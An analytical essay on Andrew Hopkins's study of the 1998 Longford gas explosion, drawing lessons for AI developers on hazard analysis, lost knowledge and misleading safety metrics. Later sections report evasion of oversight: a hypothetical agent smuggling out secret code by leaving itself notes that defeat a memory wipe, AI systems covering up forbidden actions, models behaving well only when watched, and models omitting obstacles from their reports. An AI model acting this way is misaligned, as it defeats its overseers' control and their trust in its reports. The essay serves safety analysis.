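# Andrew Hopkins's Lessons from Longford and its relevance to AI developers

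## The explosion at Longford and how Hopkins explained it

Andrew Hopkins's *Lessons from Longford* (2000) examines an industrial accident and the company in which it happened. On 25 September 1998, a vessel broke open at a natural gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, about 200 kilometres east of Melbourne. Two workers died, eight were injured, and the state lost its gas supply for about two weeks. Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, ran the plant. Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, gave expert evidence to the public inquiry. He argues that the accident was preventable and that the failures behind it were ordinary ones, likely to occur in other organisations that face major hazards. Although Hopkins did not have AI companies in mind, those building advanced AI face the same questions about how a company learns about its own dangers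 and what it does with warnings.

### The morning of 25 September 1998

Gas Plant 1, the oldest of three gas plants on the site, began operating in 1969. It took raw gas from wells under Bass Strait and removed the heavier hydrocarbons, such as ethane, propane and butane, so that mostly methane went on to homes and factories. The plant chilled the gas and sent it up through two tall vessels, the absorbers, while "lean" oil, a light oil similar to aviation kerosene, ran down through them. The lean oil absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons and left the absorbers as cold "rich" oil. Distillation columns then boiled the hydrocarbons out, which turned the rich oil back into hot lean oil. On its way back to the absorbers, the lean oil passed through a series of heat exchangers and gave up its heat to the cold oil flowing the other way.

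The lean oil also helped heat the plant. If it stopped circulating while cold liquid kept arriving from the absorbers, vessels built to run hot would become very cold.

The coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, explain how this happened, drawing largely on the inquiry's report. The automatic valve that controlled the temperature at the bottom of one absorber had been faulty for at least ten days, and operators were working a bypass valve by hand instead. Overnight, an unusually heavy flow of liquids came in from offshore. Condensate, the liquid that drops out of chilled gas, rose past the top of the absorber's gauge and spilled into the rich oil. The outgoing operator did not mention any of this to the day shift, which started at 07:00.

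A distillation column downstream then began pushing extra liquid into a tank on the lean oil circuit. As the tank filled, a controller closed the valve that let oil into it. The flow through the pumps behind that valve then fell too low, and a protective switch stopped them at 08:19. By 08:30 another set of pumps had also stopped, and lean oil was no longer circulating. Operators tried several times to restart the pumps but failed.

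Cold condensate kept flowing. By 09:30, according to the inquiry's simulations, heat exchanger GP905, which normally ran at about 100°C, had cooled to about −48°C, a temperature at which its type of steel is brittle. Ice formed on the pipework, and a neighbouring exchanger started to leak. The supervisors spent the rest of the morning dealing with the leak. By about 11:15 they had shut off the gas coming into the plant, but the vessels were still under pressure. Around noon they decided to bring back warm oil, hoping the heat would close the gap in the leaking exchanger.

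A pump started at about 12:17, and some of the warm oil reached GP905. One part of the exchanger warmed up while the part welded to it stayed cold. The temperature difference strained the weld, which cracked at about 12:25. This was a brittle fracture, the sudden cracking of metal that is too cold to bend. The inquiry concluded that the pressure inside the exchanger would not have broken it without the added stress from the warm oil.

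Engineers estimated that 20 to 25 tonnes of hydrocarbons could escape through the rupture. About 10 tonnes escaped in the first minute or two, according to *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (Clarke, 2000), a summary from the consultancy that advised the inquiry. The vapour drifted 170 metres to a group of gas-fired heaters, caught fire there and burned back to the exchanger. Peter Wilson, the most senior person on site that day, and John Lowery, an acting supervisor, died.

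GP905 stood next to a junction of pipe racks that linked all three gas plants. Flames broke the pipes, gas from elsewhere on the site fed the fire, and crews needed more than two days to put it out. The whole site stopped production. AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, an entry in a national disaster archive, reports that the disaster affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion. Full supply did not return until 14 October, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *The Long View on Longford* (2018).

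### What the Royal Commission found

The Victorian government announced a Royal Commission, its most powerful form of inquiry, on 12 October, during the shortage. Its members were Sir Daryl Dawson, a former judge of Australia's High Court, and Brian Brooks, a former operations manager at the oil and gas company Santos. Clarke describes their terms of reference as "very focused". The government asked them what had caused the accident, whether certain specific factors had contributed, and what Esso and its partner BHP should do to prevent a similar accident.

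The Commissioners' report, Dawson's *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (1999), set out what it called the "real causes". When the pumps would not restart, somebody should have realised at once that vessels downstream would become dangerously cold, and should have closed the absorber outlets. Nobody did, because neither the operators nor their supervisors knew of the danger. The Commissioners attributed that ignorance to poor training and the lack of a current procedure for a loss of lean oil. They classed other failings as contributing factors, including Esso's failure to subject Gas Plant 1 to a HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of what could go wrong in a plant).

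Hopkins accepted most of this but also asked how a large and experienced company had ended up with operators who lacked the necessary knowledge. In *What led Professor Andrew Hopkins to write?*, Hopkins recalls that a union officer, Yossi Berger, had noticed how closely the organisational causes at Longford resembled those in Hopkins's earlier study of the Moura coal mine in Queensland, where an explosion killed 11 men in 1994. Berger brought Hopkins into the Commission's hearings, and the book grew out of that work. Later inquiries have also asked why the immediate cause arose, including the Pike River Royal Commission, which investigated a coal mine disaster in New Zealand.

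### Mapping the causes

Hopkins sets out his explanation as a diagram in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*. An AcciMap arranges the causes of an accident in levels, with the most remote at the top. Hopkins took the form from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. The Longford map has five levels. The bottom level contains the physical events and the operators' actions. Above it are organisational failings (in training, incident reports, maintenance and audits), then the policies of Esso and Exxon, then government and regulation, and finally society, by which Hopkins chiefly means market forces. Hopkins says the division into five is partly arbitrary.

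An arrow from one box to another means that the first thing caused the second, in the sense that the second would not have happened without it. Where several arrows enter one box, all of those conditions were necessary, so removing any one of them should have prevented what followed.

One chain starts at the top of the map with market forces, which pushed Esso to cut costs throughout the 1990s. To save money, Esso moved its engineers away from Longford in 1992. Later changes to the plant's design caused problems that nobody dealt with properly. Operators got used to running the plant with alarms sounding to keep production going, so they stopped treating the alarms as warnings. In that state of mind, an operator mishandled the bypass valve, condensate overflowed, the pumps stopped and the exchanger froze. The engineers' absence also contributed to the explosion more directly, because no one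 on site could warn the supervisors against sending warm oil into a frozen vessel.

A different branch of Hopkins's causal diagram ends at the loss of the gas supply. Esso was Victoria's only supplier, and the state government had built neither storage reservoirs nor pipelines to other states. One party at the inquiry blamed this on an ideology of privatisation and small government. Hopkins did not think the evidence supported that claim, so he drew the link as a dotted line.

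### Who chose which causes

Each party at the Commission acknowledged only part of the network of causes. Hopkins groups their choices by three principles: protecting one's own interests, preventing another accident, and establishing legal liability.

| Party | Cause it emphasised | Principle, according to Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Esso | Errors by plant operators | Self-interest |
| Lawyers for the workforce | Esso's negligence | Self-interest |
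| Insurance Council of Australia | Esso's negligence | Self-interest, coinciding with legal liability |
| Victorian government and safety regulator | Esso alone | Self-interest |
| Counsel assisting the Commission | Failings that management could correct | Prevention |
| Victoria's peak labour council | Weak regulation | Prevention |
| The Commissioners | Training and procedures | Legal liability |

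The insurers chose their cause because they had to bear much of the cost of the shutdown and hoped to recover it from Esso. The two parties concerned with prevention chose different causes because they had different ways to bring about change. Counsel assisting took the viewpoint of management, while the labour council had some influence over government but no direct influence over Esso. Under their terms of reference, the Commissioners had to consider whether breaches of the law had contributed, and missing training and procedures were the plainest breaches.

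Nobody at the hearings emphasized two of the causes on the map. The first was that Exxon left safety to its subsidiaries. Exxon was not a party to the hearings, and nobody had a reason to press the point. The second was the market, which Hopkins calls, in an important sense, the ultimate cause of the disaster. AIDR also uses the phrase "ultimate cause", but for the Commission's finding that Esso had failed to give its employees the knowledge they needed. Both descriptions fit the same events, but they differ in how far back each inquirer chose to trace the causes.

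Hopkins infers each party's principle for selecting causes from the causes it stressed. This is persuasive for parties with money or reputation at stake, but less persuasive for the Commissioners. They stressed training and procedures, which were grounds for liability. These were also close to the operators' mistake and easy for a company to fix, so an inquiry concerned only with prevention might well have stressed them too.

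### How far the method can be trusted

Hopkins admits that any event has, in theory, an unlimited number of "but for" causes, and that his map includes only some of those that came to light at the Commission (it leaves out the metallurgy). He also admits that the test requires imagining what would have happened without each cause. This is speculation, so most of the arrows show what would probably have happened.

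The coroner's findings include a cause that the map leaves out. A non-return valve had stuck partly open, and cold vapour flowed back through one of the pumps, which made the pumps hard to restart. The Commissioners thought a prompt restart would probably have saved the exchanger, so by the "but for" test the stuck valve is as much a cause as the engineers' move. Hopkins's paper does not discuss the valve, which is sensible because other companies can learn very little from it. But the omission means that Hopkins too selects causes, mostly on the principle of prevention.

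A cause at the top of the map can also be doubtful even when each step below it is probable. If a chain has five links, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Separate routes to the same outcome improve the odds, so it matters that the engineers' absence had two such routes.

One of those routes is uncertain because it assumes that the overflow of condensate upset the distillation column and so stopped the pumps. The Commissioners state this as fact in their summary of causes. But in their technical analysis, which the coroner also quotes, they write that the cause of the column's trouble "has not been identified" and that the column should have been far from flooding under that morning's conditions. The shorter route, by which no engineer was there to object to the warm oil, avoids this problem but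 relies on a guess about what an engineer would have said.

People who heard the same evidence also disagreed about whether maintenance contributed to the accident. Hopkins argues that Esso's maintenance priorities left the faulty control valve unrepaired and so helped start the accident. Clarke, listing the Commission's findings, states that maintenance was not a contributor.

A more general difficulty is that Hopkins studied Longford because it blew up. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow objects that investigators find conditions A and B at the site of an accident and blame them, but nobody looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have made the difference. Perrow also gives an example of how hindsight changes judgement. US government inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West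 Virginia very safe, but when they returned after a serious gas release shortly afterwards, they found "an accident waiting to happen".

There is no matching plant to compare with Longford, but there was an earlier incident at Longford itself. On 28 August 1998, Gas Plant 1 lost its lean oil flow and nothing broke, because less cold liquid was flowing and the vessels never became cold enough. The training was the same and the same study was missing, so the organisational failings were evidently not sufficient for a disaster. Hopkins claims only that they were necessary, and testing that would require plants that lost their oil flow but did not have these failings. The resemblance to Moura supports his explanation a little, but less than it seems to, because he already had that type of explanation in mind when he came to Longford.

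### The dispute with Perrow

Perrow is also Hopkins's main opponent on whether such accidents are avoidable at all. Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. It concerns systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argues that a serious accident in such a system is rare but eventually inevitable, and that some of these systems are dangerous enough that society should abandon or redesign them.

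Hopkins argues instead that complexity makes accidents preventable. If an accident needs many conditions at once, people at many levels can stop it in many places.

This reply alone does not answer Perrow's point. A map drawn after a disaster shows the one chain of events that led to it, which makes it easy to see where the chain could have been broken. Beforehand, there are countless possible chains. Hopkins's book has a better answer, which the blog essay *Safety and accident analysis* highlights. Many chains lead to the same dangerous state, such as a reactor without coolant or a gas plant without warm oil, so a company that has identified that state can prepare for it without foreseeing every chain.

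Hopkins and Perrow are partly talking about different kinds of accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow separates true system accidents, in which no one did anything seriously wrong, from the far more common kind that begins with a failed component or a mistake and that people could have prevented. He puts Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the preventable group. On the evidence above, Longford belongs there too, and if so, it cannot refute his theory.

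Hopkins concludes in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it is of little use for policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) then tries to show that the theory's leading example doesn't support it, attributing the accident to management failures, especially failures to pass on information. Perrow had already granted that the company did not seem to have tried very hard, but was more alarmed by the possibility that trying harder would not have been enough.

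It is hard to say what evidence could settle this. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record never rules out a future normal accident. Hopkins's view is also hard to disprove, because an inquiry that looks hard enough at any company after a disaster will find some failure of management. Other safety researchers have mostly looked for a middle position. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on systems engineering, credits Perrow with seeing the difficulty but calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic". In *Post Normal Accident*, Le Coze (2020) finds two theses in Perrow's book and calls Hopkins the "unofficial theorist" of one.

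Hopkins's argument is the stronger one for Longford. Preparing for dangerous states works when somebody can list them in advance, and an old Esso manual, no longer in use at the plant, had done so. It included an instruction to shut down the absorbers if the lean oil stopped flowing, but not the reason for it.

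## Missing knowledge of hazards

The exchanger would not have broken if the old instruction had still been in force and somebody had followed it. Esso lost the instruction when it standardised its procedures. The instruction did not include a reason, so an editor who didn't know that cold can make steel brittle could easily have taken it for advice about production. The operators on shift in 1998 also thought of a loss of lean oil as a production problem.

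### Experience without understanding

By the Commissioners' count, the people at the leaking exchanger had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford, but none of them recognised the danger. One had worked in Gas Plant 1 since it started up in 1969. Just before the rupture, he was puzzled by a low temperature reading and turned a switch beside GP905 to send the oil around it.

Long service had taught these people how the plant behaved on ordinary days. The attempts to restart the pumps that morning show the limits of that experience. A quick press of the start button starts another pump when one is already running, but when all of them have stopped, the operator may need to hold the button down until oil flows, or the low-flow switch will shut the pump off again. The operator who tried had never started them from a complete stop and did not know this. Investigators never settled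 why the restarts failed, so the button may not have mattered, but it is a good example of how a habit that has worked for years can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The Commissioners found that no Esso training programme had covered the loss of lean oil, brittle fracture, the critical temperatures of the two exchangers, or how to shut down and start up Gas Plant 1. The operating manual in the control room did not mention a loss of lean oil either. Grant Cummings, a control room operator, testified that in 17 years at Esso nobody had directed him to read the manuals or taught him the equipment's minimum temperatures (Spindler, 1999, *Gas commission highlights safety problems*, in a left-wing weekly).

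Esso's operations manager told the inquiry that he had not known before the accident that losing lean oil for any length of time was a hazard. AIDR reports that the Commission concluded higher management also lacked the necessary knowledge.

A former plant manager maintained that the operators knew that losing lean oil was dangerous. Clarke replies that their statements and actions do not support this. The operators may still have known that the loss was dangerous without knowing that it makes steel brittle. Only the more specific knowledge would have stopped them from sending warm oil into a frozen vessel.

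In a review of the accident for insurers, the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) draws the lesson that companies often rate their training far more highly than their operators' ability to diagnose a plant in trouble justifies. Companies cannot know what the training achieved until they test that ability. A record of completed courses would not have revealed the problem at Longford.

### The engineers' move to Melbourne

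Until 1991 Esso's engineers worked at the plant every day. When the company moved them to Melbourne, it foresaw some of the loss and tried to make up for it with a data link that gave them live readings from the plant and a company aeroplane that made visits easier. But about 70 per cent of the plant's data went onto paper charts, which operators threw away after use. The engineers still visited often, but they spent more time on projects and less on monitoring the plant. Operators and supervisors took over the monitoring, but they concentrated on the day's production and did not look for slow trends or recurring faults.

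Esso expected operators to telephone the engineers when they felt the need, according to a passage from Hopkins's book quoted in *Safety and accident analysis*. This arrangement works only if the operators can tell when a problem needs an engineer. On 25 September the supervisors believed they had a leak to fix, so they had no reason to ask anyone about the properties of steel.

The Commissioners held that Esso's own rules on managing change called for a risk assessment before the move, but Esso never carried one out. Moving the people who understand a plant's pipes can matter as much as installing a new pipe, though companies more readily think of the new pipe as a change to the plant.

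The essay reports that Exxon's specialists had long understood embrittlement and that the corporation had drawn attention to it after earlier incidents. But Esso's own operations manager did not know about it, so a single engineer at Longford might not have known either. Hopkins's claim that engineers on site would have known better is more plausible for a group of engineers who worked there daily and could consult specialists elsewhere.

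### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP is a way to bring such scattered knowledge together before an accident. A team of operators, engineers and other specialists goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. For each section, they agree on what should happen, then combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature, pressure and level. For a combination such as "no flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, what protection already exists and what else the plant needs.

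With the facts that came out at the inquiry, the entry for lean oil at GP905 might look like this:

| Question | Lean oil flowing through exchanger GP905 |
|---|---|
| What should happen? | Hot oil flows continuously and keeps the exchanger at about 100°C |
| What is the deviation? | No flow |
| What could cause it? | Pumps stop because flow or the level in a tank is too low |
| What would follow? | Cold liquid keeps arriving from the absorbers; the steel cools and turns brittle; returning warm oil can crack it |
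| What protection exists? | No automatic shutdown on low temperature; no written procedure |
| What else does the plant need? | An instruction to close the absorber outlets at once, with the reason; a low-temperature shutdown; a safe way to rewarm the vessel |

The guide words make the team ask the question, but to answer it, someone on the team has to know what cold does to that type of steel. The operators at Longford could have worked out that the exchanger would freeze, but they would probably have needed an engineer to tell them that it might break.

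The Commissioners considered it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999), Exxon's own specialists wrote in an internal report that such a study would most likely have identified the hazard. They nevertheless judged Longford's procedures and training effective. It is hard to see how both can be right, since the procedures and training left out the hazard that the study would have found.

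### Why Gas Plant 1 never had one

Esso carried out HAZOPs on Gas Plant 2 in September 1994, on Gas Plant 3 that November, and on the site's crude oil plant in December 1995. Gas Plant 1 needed a HAZOP more than any of these, because it was the oldest gas plant, engineers had modified it repeatedly, and design standards had changed since 1969. Esso recognised this, planned a study for 1995 and budgeted for it every year from 1995 to 1998, but never carried it out.

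Hopkins states that Esso deferred the study "on the grounds of cost" and traces the decision to market pressure. The Commissioners were more cautious and wrote that Esso's witnesses had given no satisfactory reason. If the budget included money for the study every year, a simple shortage of funds cannot explain the delay. Managers may still have put it off to save money, or because they worried about the staff time and repairs it would require. Hopkins's explanation fits the wider pattern of cost-cutting, but it is an inference about this decision.

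Esso did carry out a different risk assessment of Gas Plant 1 in 1994. The assessors focused on broken equipment and operators' mistakes, and considered no scenario involving "no flow", "low temperatures" or "high level", all of which occurred on the day of the accident. Esso had assessed 390 risk scenarios across its operations in the area, as Exxon's specialists noted, but the one that led to the accident was not among them.

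The 1994 assessment is also a reason not to rely too heavily on studies. The assessors did notice that the plant had no good way to cut off the fuel inside it during a fire. Apparently nobody corrected this, and it made the 1998 fire far worse. Esso would very probably have learned about the danger of the cold exchanger from a HAZOP, but it would still have had to act on that knowledge.

### Hazard identification at AI developers

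Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each one triggers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at how the companies decide which dangers to list. Some of the frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none describes a systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be very sure that the list is complete.

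The paper proposes STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. While a HAZOP team starts from a section of plant and asks how conditions there could depart from the design, an STPA analyst starts from the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each process, including people, teams and software. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these failures could happen.

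Mylius does not discuss Longford, but STPA fits the accident well. Closing the absorber outlets was a control action that nobody took, and sending warm oil into a frozen vessel was one taken when it should not have been. STPA also suits accidents in which the system fails even though its parts work properly. The switch that stopped the lean oil pumps worked as designed, but by protecting the pumps it endangered the exchanger.

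To demonstrate the method, Mylius analyses an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out secret code. Other software and human auditors watch the agent, and the system wipes the agent's memory between tasks. Mylius finds several ways this arrangement could fail. The agent could leave itself notes in the company's file store, which would defeat the memory wipe. The safety team could hesitate too long before shutting the agent down. An auditor could judge malicious work to be trustworthy.

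People in a good workshop might have thought of all of these, so the demonstration does not prove that companies are missing them. The method's advantage is that another person can check which questions the analyst asked. Some evidence of its practical value comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

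Mylius read frameworks from 2024 and 2025, so the finding may no longer hold. Companies revise these documents, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison on the versions in force in late 2026. Companies may also use methods they do not publish, or fail to apply the ones they describe. Esso's manuals described HAZOPs in detail, but its oldest gas plant never had one. Anyone assessing an AI developer should therefore ask for the completed analysis of a particular system, with the names of the participants and a record of what the company did about each item.

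Engineers from Longford's industry have started to make such comparisons. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a writer with a background in refining and chemicals, applies ideas such as probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious different failures would be. It was published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI.

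### Staff turnover and code written by AI

A company can also lose knowledge when staff leave, or never gain it because a machine did the work. Both are concerns for AI developers, whose staff often change employers and whose models can write their code. There is little evidence on either, and there seems to be no study of how turnover has affected safety knowledge at these companies.

Longford gives limited support to the worry that staff turnover erodes knowledge of hazards, because its operators stayed for decades and the company still forgot why the absorbers had to be shut. Keeping staff does little good if nobody writes down the reasons for what they do. An AI developer could lose a safeguard in the same way if an engineer removed a check to speed up the system and had no record of which failure it prevented.

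The nearest evidence on automated work comes from other fields. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on research going back to 1983 to argue that people make poor backups for automation because they become complacent and lose track of what the system is doing when they are not actively in control. The paper's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when neither the automated system nor the human safety driver prevented the collision.

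Unlike someone supervising a car, a code reviewer can stop, reread a passage and run tests. But a reviewer who approves large amounts of working code every day is in a similar position to the operator of a plant that nearly always runs well, and may understand the code much less than someone who had to write it. The insurers' point about testing competence applies here, and a company could measure any gap in understanding by asking its engineers to diagnose planted faults without AI.

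### Hazards that nobody understands yet

The largest difference between Longford and advanced AI is that the knowledge missing at Longford already existed, while much of the equivalent knowledge about the most capable AI systems may not exist anywhere. Metallurgists understood brittle fracture, Exxon knew about it, and an old manual contained the right instruction.

Interpretability researchers try to supply this missing knowledge by studying what happens inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year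 earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This does not show that full understanding is impossible. One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody urgently needs to find out why. But two leading companies are building and releasing models while their specialists spend less effort on explaining them completely.

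Lindsey also worries that researchers are losing an existing source of knowledge. They can often catch problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Longford had a simpler version of this problem. The level gauge on the absorber covered only the normal range, so once the condensate rose above that range, nobody could tell how high it was.

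Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, argues that the missing understanding prevents engineers from using their usual methods. Former colleagues of Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, built parts for nuclear missiles and for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what a device had to do and what conditions it would meet, and they understood it well enough to predict its behaviour in numbers. They compared these predictions with many kinds of tests to find what they had overlooked. The sun probe's component worked the first time, although nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

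AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can do. Byrnes imagines one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could write down what it should do on a given day, because its value lies in thinking of things nobody has thought of. Its inventions would also be changing the world it worked in. Byrnes still considers the engineers' standards relevant, because an AGI able to seize power permanently would have to behave well the first time it could do so, and the engineers' methods are the only ones known to give a new system a fair chance of behaving well the first time. So researchers need the understanding even though they have no idea yet how to get it.

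Byrnes argues that it is not enough for engineers to specify what an AI must not do, because a clever system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions read literally, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will obey their spirit. Even if AI improves gradually, learning by trial and error may not be enough either, Byrnes argues, because tests under safe conditions are a poor guide to behaviour under very different ones. A car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain.

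Kroll and colleagues start from almost the opposite position, calling it an error to assume that AI is so novel that safety has to be reinvented. In their reading of past disasters, including Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, people knew of the hazards beforehand but organisations failed to act. They also say that surprising behaviour in complex, poorly understood systems is nothing new. They want developers to study the whole system of people, incentives and software instead of relying on a model's test scores.

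Kroll and colleagues do not refute Byrnes's argument, which concerns the risks from hypothetical future AI that they explicitly set aside. They have the better case about the systems companies run today. An agent that copies secret code is a hazard anyone can name, and Mylius shows how to look for ways it could happen. The Longford accident also supports them, since Exxon's knowledge did not help operators who never received it. Byrnes has the stronger argument about systems far more capable than their makers, because past disasters whose causes people already understood cannot show that people will always understand the causes of future ones in time.

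A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests narrowing the gap by using methods like STPA to specify the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could occur, while leaving the rest of the system's behaviour open. This is close to Hopkins's answer to Perrow, that a company can prepare for a dangerous state without foreseeing every route to it. The approach could in principle have worked at Longford because a thermometer could detect the dangerous state. Developers can detect an agent sending code to an outside address in much the same way. They can just as easily specify a state in which the agent behaves well only because it believes someone is watching, but nobody has a dependable way to detect that state.

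A question the developer can't answer is still worth writing down, because it shows what the developer doesn't know. Esso never asked what would happen to Gas Plant 1 without lean oil. A developer that asks the equivalent question about its system, and can't answer it, can restrict the system or delay its release until it knows more. Kroll and colleagues argue that whether it does so depends on whether it agreed in advance to treat such a concern as decisive.

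## Injury rates, incident reports and audits as evidence of safety

Esso judged its safety by how often its workers were injured, and Hopkins reports that it had cut its lost-time injury rate practically to zero before the explosion. He argues that this success helped cause the accident, because Esso concentrated on the dangers reflected in that rate and paid too little attention to others.

### What the injury rate measured

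A lost-time injury (LTI) is one that keeps somebody off work. The rate adjusts the number of injuries for the amount of work:

LTI rate = (lost-time injuries ÷ hours worked) × 1,000,000

At a site where 500 people each work 2,000 hours a year, the total is a million hours, so one sprained ankle that keeps a worker off the job gives the site a rate of 1 lost-time injury per million hours for that year. If all ten casualties of the explosion counted as lost-time injuries, they would raise the rate as much as ten such sprained ankles.

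Most lost-time injuries come from falls, lifting and similar everyday mishaps. Preventing them is called personal safety. Process safety means preventing rare releases, fires and explosions, and it depends on temperatures, pressures, valves and what the operators know. Some carefulness probably carries over from one to the other, but a workforce can be very good at avoiding falls without knowing about brittle fracture. In his 2018 interview with IChemE, Hopkins named the wider recognition of this distinction as a major consequence of Longford.

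A record of no explosions is more relevant than a low injury rate, but explosions are so rare that the record is weak evidence of safety too. If a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year, the probability that it goes five years without an explosion is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 0.999⁵, or 99.5 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely would be only 51 per cent confident in the lower one after five years without an explosion. It would take about 250 such years to make the lower risk ten times as likely as the higher one.

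Gas Plant 1 ran for 29 years before it exploded. A plant with a constant 1 in 100 risk of exploding each year has a 75 per cent chance of lasting that long. A company therefore needs to count something that happens more often than explosions but has the same causes. The obvious candidate is process upsets, which are departures from normal plant conditions, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### The faulty valve

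Hopkins links the injury rate to the explosion in two ways, one of which is through repairs. Esso gave priority to equipment it considered critical to safety. According to Hopkins, the people who judged this asked whether a breakdown might cause a slip, trip or fall, not whether it might endanger the plant. The absorber's faulty control valve therefore waited two weeks for repair, and Hopkins traces the accident to an operator's mistake with its bypass.

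Between 1993 and 1998, Esso reduced its maintenance staff at Longford from 67 to 58. Critics objected to the cuts and to how the company ranked repair jobs, but the Commissioners found that neither had contributed to the accident.

Nobody disputed that the valve was faulty. Hopkins is right only if better priorities would have led to its repair in time and a working valve would have kept the lean oil pumps running. The Commissioners' technical analysis never established what upset the distillation column, so the second condition is doubtful and this is the weaker of his two arguments.

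### The upset of 28 August 1998

Hopkins found that staff used Esso's incident reporting system for events that had caused a lost-time injury or might have. When Gas Plant 1 lost its lean oil flow on 28 August, four weeks before the explosion, ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. The event injured nobody, and staff did not report it. Hopkins argues that a report would have led to a thorough investigation, a new procedure and training, and that trained operators would not have sent warm oil into a frozen vessel.

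The Commissioners supported him on this. They thought that a report would very probably have revealed the danger and the ways to avert it, and that staff should have reported the event under Esso's existing rules. Hopkins adds that nobody thought to do so because people had come to see the reporting system as one for injuries.

Four weeks is not long for an investigation, and investigators who did not know that cold makes steel brittle might have treated the event as a production problem. But a short warning not to send warm oil into an iced-up exchanger would probably have been enough, even if the training programme was not finished in time.

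### The 1998 audit

In March and April 1998, about six months before the explosion, an Exxon team assessed how well Esso was applying the corporation's safety management system. Exxon had developed this system after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and other companies admired it. The team concluded that Esso had applied it successfully and that managers were closely involved.

The Commissioners found serious failings in several of the areas the system covered, including risk assessment, training and operating procedures, and concluded that the audit team's method was flawed. They also described the system as repetitive, circular and hard to understand, and thought its administration had become disconnected from the work of the plant. The auditors most likely praised the system because they looked at the paperwork and the managers' part in it instead of testing what operators knew, for example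 by asking a few of them what to do if the lean oil stopped.

Hopkins argues that "any audit which conveys only good news is a bad audit." He writes that the auditors examined the incident reporting system but did not notice that nobody used it for major process upsets, even shutdowns. They also did not notice that Gas Plant 1 had never had a HAZOP. As a result, Esso's board received no bad news.

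Taken literally, this rule would mean rejecting an accurate audit of a faultless plant. But Hopkins told IChemE in 2018 that there is always bad news at the lower levels of an organisation, so if managers hear none, it is not reaching them. An audit that does report bad news is not necessarily a good one, because auditors can report many small faults and still miss the serious one.

### Managing the measure

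Companies can also distort measures of process safety. Many sort process safety events into tiers, with T1 as the most serious. Hopkins told IChemE that companies put enormous effort into finding reasons to class an event as T2 or lower, when they could be learning from it. They closely examine events classed as T1, but seldom check whether a T2 event should have been a T1.

Rechecking only the events classed as T1, the more serious category, lowers the T1 count even if nobody lies. Suppose 20 events belong in T1, but staff mistakenly put five of them in T2 and five T2 events in T1. The T1 count is still 20. If managers then recheck only the T1 events, they remove the five that don't belong there and report 15, while five serious events remain in T2. Trish Kerin, the process safety specialist who interviewed Hopkins, had heard of organisations that called fires "thermal events".

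### What AI developers measure

Nobody appears to have applied the argument about injury rates to AI developers, and it only partly fits them. Developers publish measures of everyday failures. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, in two tests. These results matter to customers, but they are weak evidence about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

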